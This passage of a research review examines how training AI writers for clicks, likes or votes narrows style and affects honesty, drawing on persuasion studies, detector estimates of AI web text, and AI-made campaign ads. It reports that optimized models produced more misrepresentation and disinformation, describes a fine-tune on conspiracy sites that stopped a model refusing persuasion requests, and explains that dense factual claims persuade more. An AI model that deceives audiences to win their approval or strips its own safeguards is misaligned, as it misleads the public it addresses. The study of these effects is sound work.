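The trial did not measure whether AdLlama's texts made more false promises or persuaded more people to buy. The training objective contains no penalty for false claims. The team trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

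The paper also did not measure variety across advertisers, and it leaves the diversity of advertisements on the platform to future work. The extra variations are not evidence of that diversity, because thousands of advertisers could each receive much the same three new versions of a text, as with the four writers who consulted one chatbot.

AdLlama learned from human-written texts in a single round of training. The team suggests feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training, which would let the model follow new trends and try formats absent from the old data. Depending on how much the model experiments, this loop could add variety or reduce it through repeated selection.

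### How optimization narrows output

The training objective shows when narrowing should occur. Let qᵢ be the probability that the original model uses format i, pᵢ the probability after training, and rᵢ the format's score after any length penalty. The objective is then

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the second sum is the drift. At the best possible mix, shifting a little probability from one format to another cannot raise the total. This requires rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) to be the same for every format, which gives

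pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each format's original probability by exp(rᵢ / β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the original model uses ten formats equally often, and one of them scores 1 higher than the rest.

| β | Share of the favoured format | Effective number of formats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10.0 |
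| 1 | 23% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.4 |

The last three rows differ only in the drift penalty; the audience's preference is the same. With a strong penalty the model still uses all ten formats, but with a weak one it uses almost only the favoured format. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the favoured format by 148. If writers copied one another and the favoured format had a 5% advantage in each round, the same change would take about 102 rounds.

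Even a slight preference can have this effect. A format that wins 57% of comparisons has a reward lead of only 0.28, but training raises its share from 10% to 31% at β = 0.2, and to 97% at β = 0.05. If the reward model overrates a format by 0.28, training amplifies that error in the same way.

Two features of the formula limit the narrowing. Because training multiplies the original probabilities, a format the original model never uses keeps a probability of zero, however well it would score. The scores also depend on the request, so different formats can win for different products. If ten industries each favour a different format, the effective number of formats at β = 0.2 is 1.4 within each industry but still 10 across all of them. Whether an optimized model narrows the advertisements people see depends on whether the same format wins in every industry.

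The formula describes the theoretical end point of training, and developers often stop earlier, as Meta did. But actual results can come close to the theoretical one. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on quality alone, it lost more than half of its distinct answers.

### Honesty under competition

A training objective that doesn't reward truth could still produce honest text if honest text wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. In every task, El and Zou instructed the models to be appealing but stay faithful to the source.

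For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the people, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model to write the messages that the majority had preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

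Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Test | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
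| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49. In Llama's posts it fell by more than a quarter, from about 80 to 57, even though the audience preferred the trained model's posts. Training for likes therefore had opposite effects on two similar models. Every other row shows a rise, but some are tiny. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

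"Disinformation" here means a number that does not appear in the source. This definition covers a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. It would also cover a true figure that the model drew from another source, but exclude a false claim that contains no numbers. The test for populism is whether a text uses phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". A candidate can use such phrases without deceiving anyone, so their spread is better evidence of a change in style than of manipulation.

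Some of the paper's headline figures combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure came from the Llama model trained only on winning messages, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model that also learned from reasons, which increased sales by 5.9%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The vote share figure came from a Llama run that produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The other two figures came from a Qwen run that gained 2.4% in vote share. The social media figures come from a single run. When the sales and election figures are paired by run, the gains still accompany increases in these harms, but the amounts differ from those in the abstract.

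The gains are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%, not increases in sales or votes. A gain of 6.3 means that the trained model won 56.3% of the time.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, often by a larger margin than before. Populism rose in all four runs, by 19% on average, and misrepresentation by an average of 18%. Election disinformation showed no average change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% in one run and fell in the other three. Models can therefore become better at winning an audience without producing more disinformation, but whether they do depends on the model and the audience.

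A check with real people supports part of the result. Participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but made no actual purchases. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies. The comparison also cannot show that people preferred misleading pitches, because nearly all of the trained model's pitches passed the misrepresentation test.

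El and Zou note that real audiences, unlike the simulated ones, may know the facts and penalize made-up claims. A real buyer who finds that the "silicone" watch case is plastic can return it and leave a bad review, whereas the simulated shoppers never received a product.

When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on these tasks through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the other two.

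### Changed opinions and dense claims

A like or a choice between two pitches is a weak sign that anyone has changed their mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured opinions directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

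"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" reports that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. One post-training method used a reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, a result that a campaign with modest resources could reproduce.

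Imitating past successes worked less well. The team also trained the Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but the gain was only 0.3 points, which could be chance. This is the closest these studies come to testing the LinkedIn writer's method, and it suggests that a model may learn less from a set of successful examples than from comparing alternatives.

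But Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the reverse with 835 people in the United States. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale. Training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments then added almost nothing. Those pairs came from the same collection as the examples, so they may have added little new information. The study used fixed texts instead of conversations, and the team did not register its plans in advance. Together the two experiments show that training can make a model more persuasive, but not which kind of training generally works best.

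Hackenburg and colleagues got their clearest evidence about format by prompting the models to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts and evidence. The instruction to provide information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction.

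Models tended to be more persuasive when prompts led them to make more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The most effective format therefore need not be emotional. Negative words in headlines attract a few more clicks, but in these conversations a stream of apparent facts changed more minds than stories or moral appeals did. If a company trained one model to get clicks and another to change opinions, the two could end up writing quite differently.

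Some of those apparent facts were false. The researchers had an AI model with web access check the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims overall as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selection by the reward model also reduced accuracy among the Llama models, but only by about 2 percentage points.

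The number of inaccurate claims rises faster than their percentage, because the total number of claims rises too. The team used its results to estimate the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16%, which raises the number of inaccurate claims from about one to about seven. In a nine-minute conversation, it would make a claim every 24 seconds, too fast for most people to check.

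The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the messages persuade. When the team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But persuasiveness was also unrelated to the number of false claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If false claims don't make messages more persuasive, a developer could reward dense but accurate argument and lose little persuasiveness. Without a check on accuracy, the same optimization would still fill public debate with unintended errors.

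OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o show how large the effect of post-training can be. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, and nothing indicates that the company was trying to make the model persuasive.

Personalization added little. When the researchers gave some models information about the participant's views, age, gender or politics, persuasion increased by 0.4 points on average. Such a small gain gives persuaders only a weak reason to write differently for different people, and the same fact-heavy approach worked best on average across hundreds of issues. This suggests sameness of format but not of content, since the facts would still differ from one issue to the next.

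### AI compared with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with one another, so their results do not show whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies that compared AI with people, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

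About 76% of the variation between the results came from something other than chance, so the average combines results that really differ. The model, the subject and the form of the exchange together seemed to explain most of this variation, and the results favoured AI more in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results, so these patterns may not be real. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The models also had not received the kind of persuasion training that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

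Two later experiments found a small advantage for AI-written appeals when real money was at stake. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed six short appeals from cancer charities to about 650 people in each experiment. GPT-4.5 had written three of the appeals and people had written the other three. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or give some or all of it to the charities.

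In the first experiment, the human writers had academic training in behavioural science. AI-written appeals received an average of 14.2% of the 10-cent bonus, and human-written ones received 12.7%. In the second, the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, and the averages were 13.3% for AI-written appeals and 10.5% for human-written ones. The differences were 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent per appeal. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser, and decisions about 10 cents may not predict decisions about $100.

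All six appeals competed for the same bonus, so an AI-written appeal could gain at the expense of the others. The experiments do not show that charities would raise more in total if all of them switched to AI. Each charity would still have a reason to switch, because one that kept using human writers would receive a smaller share.

The donation experiments also show why the choice of reward matters. Participants could like or dislike each appeal, but these reactions were only loosely related to how much they gave, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 (1 would be a perfect correlation). A charity that trained a model on likes would partly be teaching it to write appeals that people enjoy but that don't lead them to donate.

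Personalization again had mixed results. Caffier and colleagues tailored some appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religion. In the first experiment, the tailored appeals raised no more than general ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general appeals. A gain of that size would give charities some reason to vary their appeals, although appeals tailored to a different kind of reader did no better than general ones.

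### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined which persuasive techniques models use when people ask for help but not for persuasion, as most do. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. They told the models to be persuasive in some conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in others.

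Of 7,657 replies that AI wrote without being told to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique from a standard list. Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63% did.

| Source | Replies with an appeal to logic |
|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 22.6% |
| AI, minimal instructions | 68.9% |
| AI, told to persuade | 77.4% |

Reddit users relied more on negative emotion and on personal testimony. They sometimes also used threats, which the models never did.

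These figures do not measure manipulation, because the list of techniques includes giving reasons and offering encouragement, and a good answer to a question about marketing should contain some logic. Poungpeth and colleagues did not test whether the replies changed anyone's mind. They used one AI model to play the users and another to label the techniques.

With minimal instructions, about a fifth of the models' replies encouraged the user to reflect on the question. When the researchers asked the models to persuade, fewer than 4% of replies did so, and the models more often framed the issue to favour one side.

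Qwen3 offered more affirmation and positive emotion than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence. All the models varied their techniques with the subject, and encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health compared with 20% overall. But it made little difference whether the simulated user asked a question, told a story, argued or vented, and logic was the most common technique in every case. Many writers who talk to their chatbots in very different ways may therefore get much the same kind of argument, similar to the kind Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive.

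## AI writing in published posts, news, advertising and speech

Experiments and company trials show how AI can change writing, but they don't measure how much AI writing the public reads. Researchers measure this by running published text through detectors, programs that estimate from word choice and sentence patterns whether AI wrote or edited it. Detectors make mistakes, and estimates of AI use differ widely depending on how researchers handle these errors.

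### How much of the web AI writes

The largest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. By the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9–24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

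| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if other well-linked sites link to it. The most central group has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The lower groups include small businesses, such as a dog-walking service. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time in the most central group, although it holds only about 4% of the pages. The 24% figure may therefore overstate how much AI writing people see.

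People who find pages through a chatbot may see more AI writing. *RAG Collapse* reports that a detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those it cited in June.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, a much lower figure. Both teams used an open detector made by the company Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for the detector's errors.

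### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Let p be the true share of AI-written pages, c the share of those pages that the detector catches, and e the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. The share of all pages it flags is

f = pc + (1 − p)e,

so the true share is

p = (f − e) / (c − e).

On English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues found that the open detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text. In tests on labelled English text, it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated writing. If 300 of 1,000 pages were AI-written, the detector would flag about 218 of them and 32 of the human-written ones, or 25% of all the pages. The formula corrects that 25% to the true 30%.

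The team's actual model combined two detectors and let the error rates vary by type of page. This matters because the open detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To estimate these rates, the researchers assumed AI had written almost nothing on the web before 2022, so they counted any flag on an older page as an error. It is harder to estimate how much AI text a detector misses. Much of the labelled text came from models released around 2023, and the detector caught only 36% of it in languages other than English. If the detector misses a larger share of text by current models, the true share of AI text is higher than 24%.

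Correcting for detector errors probably explains only part of the gap between the two English-language figures. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 72.5% of AI-written pages, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, still far below 32.8%. The detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI-written pages to account for the whole difference. The teams also used different cut-offs for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

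Old pages also lower the total. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. But only 10–15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random sample.

Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. When AI writing is this uncommon, false alarms make up a large share of what a detector flags. If 90 of 1,000 articles were AI-written, the open detector's error rates imply 65 correct flags and 41 wrong ones, so nearly four in ten flags would be false. Pangram's commercial detector makes far fewer such errors, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

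Estimates for social media are less reliable. The figure of more than 40% for long LinkedIn posts comes from Pangram, which sells detectors. Wu and colleagues found that the open detector put 23% of LinkedIn posts from 2025–26 in its highest class, for AI-generated text, but also 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release.

### What LinkedIn users reward

Wu and colleagues collected 995,629 posts of at least 50 words that 420,288 authors published between June 2025 and February 2026. The detector gave each post an AI score from 0 to 1. Recent posts averaged 0.50, but posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.39, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that AI wrote half of a post.

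The main analysis compared posts by the same author, which removes differences between famous and unknown people. It used 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts, it received 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The median post in the full sample drew 76, so the gain is about one extra reaction or comment.

The team then found that ten features of the posts together accounted for 92.4% of this association. Length contributed 59.9 percentage points, and having fewer links contributed 34.0. Requests to comment, share or follow, combined with closing questions, contributed 4.8. Formatting and sentiment slightly offset these contributions.

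Posts that asked for comments received about 60% more of them than the same author's other posts. But only 3.1% of posts made such a request, so these requests explain little of the overall association.

The next table compares the fifth of authors with the highest average AI scores with the fifth with the lowest.

| Average per author | Highest AI scores | Lowest AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that ask for comments | 3.4% | 1.0% |
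| Posts that ask readers to share | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Posts that ask readers to follow | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Posts with a link | 12.3% | 33.2% |
| Posts about politics | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Posts about work and employment | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Words per post | 173 | 144 |
| Posts in nine months | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The heaviest AI users asked for comments more than three times as often as the lightest but wrote about politics much less. A LinkedIn feed with more AI writing might therefore contain more appeals for attention and fewer political arguments. The table does not show whether AI changed these authors' habits or whether people who already wrote this way adopted it more readily.

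Comparing an author's own posts leaves a similar doubt. A consultant might use a chatbot for an announcement she cares about and write a quick comment on the news herself. The announcement would probably do better either way. The detector could also create part of the association by giving higher scores to long, polished human posts that readers like. Running the same analysis on posts from before ChatGPT would test this, because ChatGPT could not have caused any association found there.

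LinkedIn's ranking system further complicates the result. Authors got 17% less engagement on their posts with links than on their posts without them. Readers may dislike links, or LinkedIn may show those posts to fewer people. Either would give writers a reason to leave links out.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting histories. Engagement per post rose 5.6% for authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1, and fell 6.4% for those whose score fell by at least 0.1. The first group posted 10.7% more often, but the second group also posted 4.5% more often, so AI use alone does not explain the growth in posting.

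Comparing different authors gives a less favourable picture of AI. After adjustment for follower counts, authors whose average score was 0.1 higher got about 1.4% less engagement but 13% more comments. An individual may gain from using AI on a particular post even if heavy users don't do better overall.

The researchers did not measure how similar the posts were to one another. Two of the study's seven authors work for a company called Artificial Societies. The US National Science Foundation supported the research.

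### Variety in writing style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured variety directly in more than 880,000 texts. Nature Asia, in its press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), concluded simply that AI tools are making writing styles more similar. The study's evidence for this is much stronger from controlled rewriting than from published text.

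The team scored each published text for the complexity of its writing and tracked the variance, or spread, of these scores month by month. A low variance means that most texts are about equally complex.

| Texts | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Did earlier AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Already falling | Fell faster | Yes |
| Stories on Reddit | No clear trend | Began to fall | Yes |
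| Local news on the site Patch | Rising slightly | Dropped suddenly, then fell | Not significantly |

Variance in the abstracts was already falling by 0.0008 a month before the decline sped up to 0.0022 a month. If the old trend had continued, it would account for over a third of the later decline. The sudden drop in variance in local news is also hard to attribute to AI, because newsrooms are unlikely to have changed how they wrote in the month ChatGPT appeared. A change in what Patch published could also have caused the drop, and the news data end only a year after it.

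The prediction test for Reddit is fragile. It predicted each month's variance from AI use and variance in each of the previous 20 months. This required estimating more than 40 coefficients from 63 usable months, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

For the second kind of evidence, the team took 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT and asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 to rewrite them, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Only the models changed the texts, so any change in variance came from their rewriting. The paper's main result is a 21–50% fall in variance. A 50% fall makes the typical distance from the average about 29% smaller.

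Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results. In one exception, Llama's grammar corrections raised the variance of scientific abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0111. Polishing with AI usually makes styles more alike, but these models are now old.

The rewritten texts kept nearly the same meaning as measured by embedding similarity, with 87% scoring above 0.95 against their originals. But this score could miss a lost qualification or a change in emphasis.

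Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to guess authors' traits from their original writing, then tested them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about 6 points on average. The programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and more often guessed that writers were older. They were trained only on the originals, so a program trained on AI-polished text might recover some of the lost clues. Still, readers may also find it harder to tell writers apart when everyone's prose has gone through the same tool.

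### AI's favourite words in news and speech

Another approach counts words that AI models favour instead of using detectors. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) cut news sentences from 2020–21 in half, asked a small version of GPT-4.1 to complete as many as 100,000 of them in each language, and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human endings and 5,180 of the model's. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

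Juzek took the 20 words that the model most overused in each of 34 languages and checked how often they appeared in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in 26 of the languages, with an average increase of 15.1% across all 34. Words that people and the model used about equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became 25.5% more common in English and 70.8% more common in German, but a third less common in Persian.

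GPT-3.5, an older model, favoured nearly the same words, with a correlation of 0.92, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned words journalists were already taking up. A change in the mix of news sites is harder to rule out, because the collection does not record the source of each sentence. Juzek also found that some of the words were slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, and he does not claim that AI caused the increase.

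The same words have spread in speech. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They looked for words that ChatGPT often added when it edited human writing, especially "delve".

The team used a synthetic control to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. This was a mix of words that ChatGPT did not favour, weighted to match the trend in "delve" before November 2022. In the academic talks, use of "delve" rose well above this estimate after that date (p = 0.010). Use of several other words that ChatGPT favours grew by 25–50% a year, though use of many others did not change.

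Academics might have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, so the podcasts provide a better test of conversational speech. Use of "delve" rose significantly in podcasts about science and technology, business, and education, but not in those about religion or sport. The three significant results had p-values of 0.03 or 0.04, but a standard correction for testing five subjects would require 0.01, so the evidence from conversation is suggestive at best. It also cannot show whether speakers picked up the word from a chatbot, an AI-written article or a colleague.

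Growth in a word that AI favours can even increase variety at first. Suppose speakers choose "examine" 60% of the time, "explore" 39% and "delve" 1%, which gives an effective number of variants of about 2.1. If "delve" grows to 5% as the other two decline, that number rises to 2.3. Variety would fall only if "delve" later displaced the others. These studies therefore provide clearer evidence that AI's vocabulary is entering public language than that public language is becoming uniform.

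### Scientific articles

A study of more than 400,000 scientific articles found that after ChatGPT's release, authors each published more articles, and the articles became more alike in content and style. 刘 (Liu, 2026) describes the study in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI Homogenizing Culture and Thought?"), a Chinese newspaper article.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares papers from outside the United States that showed signs of AI help with similar papers that did not. This is better than only comparing articles from before and after ChatGPT, which cannot by itself show that AI was responsible. The AI-assisted papers moved closer to American scientific English, with no sign of a trend before ChatGPT. But the extra similarity was only 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure amounts to about 0.003 on a scale where average similarity already exceeded 0.8.

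The change may also benefit authors who are not writing in their first language. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) cites evidence that these authors account for most of the recent rise in the complexity of abstracts, and describes AI as a linguistic equalizer. Their papers lose some individuality when they read like those of native speakers, but reviewers may judge the results more fairly.

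### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI adoption has been faster in political advertising than in scientific writing. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter for the US midterm elections. The $187 million total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

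*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that some campaigns used AI images in place of stock footage, while one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. The true proportion of undisclosed AI ads could be higher, since researchers are more likely to miss an ad without a label.

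Campaigns have some reason not to label AI content, because AI labels reduced engagement in a TikTok study that Wu and colleagues cite. But missing labels are a poor measure of manipulation, since an unlabelled AI picture of a wheat field misleads hardly anyone, and a fabricated speech may mislead people even when it is labelled, if they miss the label.

The spending figures show that campaigns were willing to pay to distribute AI-made ads. They do not show whether the ads changed votes, or whether they deceived more people than the ads campaigns would otherwise have bought, because the election, unlike Meta's AdLlama trial, had no randomly chosen comparison group. The figures also do not show whether the ads resembled one another.

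### Other reasons why writing might converge

Platforms gave people reasons to write alike before chatbots were common. If LinkedIn posts with links do badly, writers can learn from their own results to leave links out. Chatbots may speed up that learning, but a study comparing posts from 2019 and 2026 would not separate the effects of platforms and chatbots. The earlier decline in variance among scientific abstracts shows that convergence can also happen where nobody is competing for likes.

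A change in who publishes can also raise the average similarity between articles. If a collection contains equal numbers of articles from two fields, half of all pairs come from the same field. If one field grows to 80% of the articles, 68% of pairs do. Average similarity would then rise even if every scientist kept writing as before. AI could contribute by helping some people publish more, which is different from writers adopting a chatbot's style. Researchers can separate the two by following the same authors over time, as Wu and colleagues did for engagement.

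People's efforts not to sound like AI work against the spread of its style. Use of "delve" in scientific writing declined after researchers identified it as a sign of AI text. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* gives two possible reasons: writers became aware of this, or newer models used the word less. Liu reports that more and more people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, but gives no figures.

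Bestvater and colleagues' counts from web pages published after ChatGPT's release fit this account in part. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Words that AI favours, such as "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

AI's favoured words and the "not just X" construction became slightly less common in 2026, even though AI writing was spreading and em dashes continued to rise. Writers may be removing the signs they recognize, or newer models may produce fewer of them, but a single small decline could also be chance. The longer-term increase depends heavily on the starting date. The frequency of favoured words more than doubled from early 2023, when few pages could have been published since ChatGPT's release, but rose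 by only 21% from late 2023.

Writers have good reason to worry about being suspected of using AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. To avoid sounding like AI, honest writers may abandon habits they had long before chatbots existed. If they all abandon the same habits, their writing could become more alike.

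Alberto Acerbi, who has studied how culture spreads using models of fashion and experiments with ChatGPT, expects culture to resist uniformity. Liu reports that Acerbi argues globalization has reduced variety by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. Liu attributes this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive. The decline of popular baby names shows that this desire can limit how common any one choice becomes.

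But new subcultures may add little to the variety that most people see. Suppose two formats each make up half of all posts, and then 50 new formats together take 1%. The number of formats rises from 2 to 52, but the effective number rises only from 2.0 to about 2.2. Acerbi can be right that new cultures keep appearing even if most readers still see the same two formats.

### Whether anyone is tracking manipulation

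None of these datasets tracks manipulative formats over time. Visokay and colleagues record whether AI helped write a page but don't assess its honesty. Juzek and Yakura's team both count words, and Sourati's team measures style. The Wesleyan Media Project's count covers a single election and records disclosure rather than deception.

The LinkedIn data come closest. Wu and colleagues have 109,355 sufficiently long posts from before ChatGPT, so a researcher could check whether requests for comments have become more common since. She would have to account for different companies having supplied the old and new posts, and separate open requests, such as "tell me what you think", from misleading ones, such as a promise of a free guide that does not exist.

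Invented testimonials and statistics would be harder to study, because no phrase reliably identifies them. Researchers could draw a random sample of posts from each year since about 2018 and ask people who do not know the posts' dates to check the claims. If false claims became more common after 2022, researchers could compare authors who took up AI with similar authors who did not. The sample would also show whether the false claims were becoming more alike.
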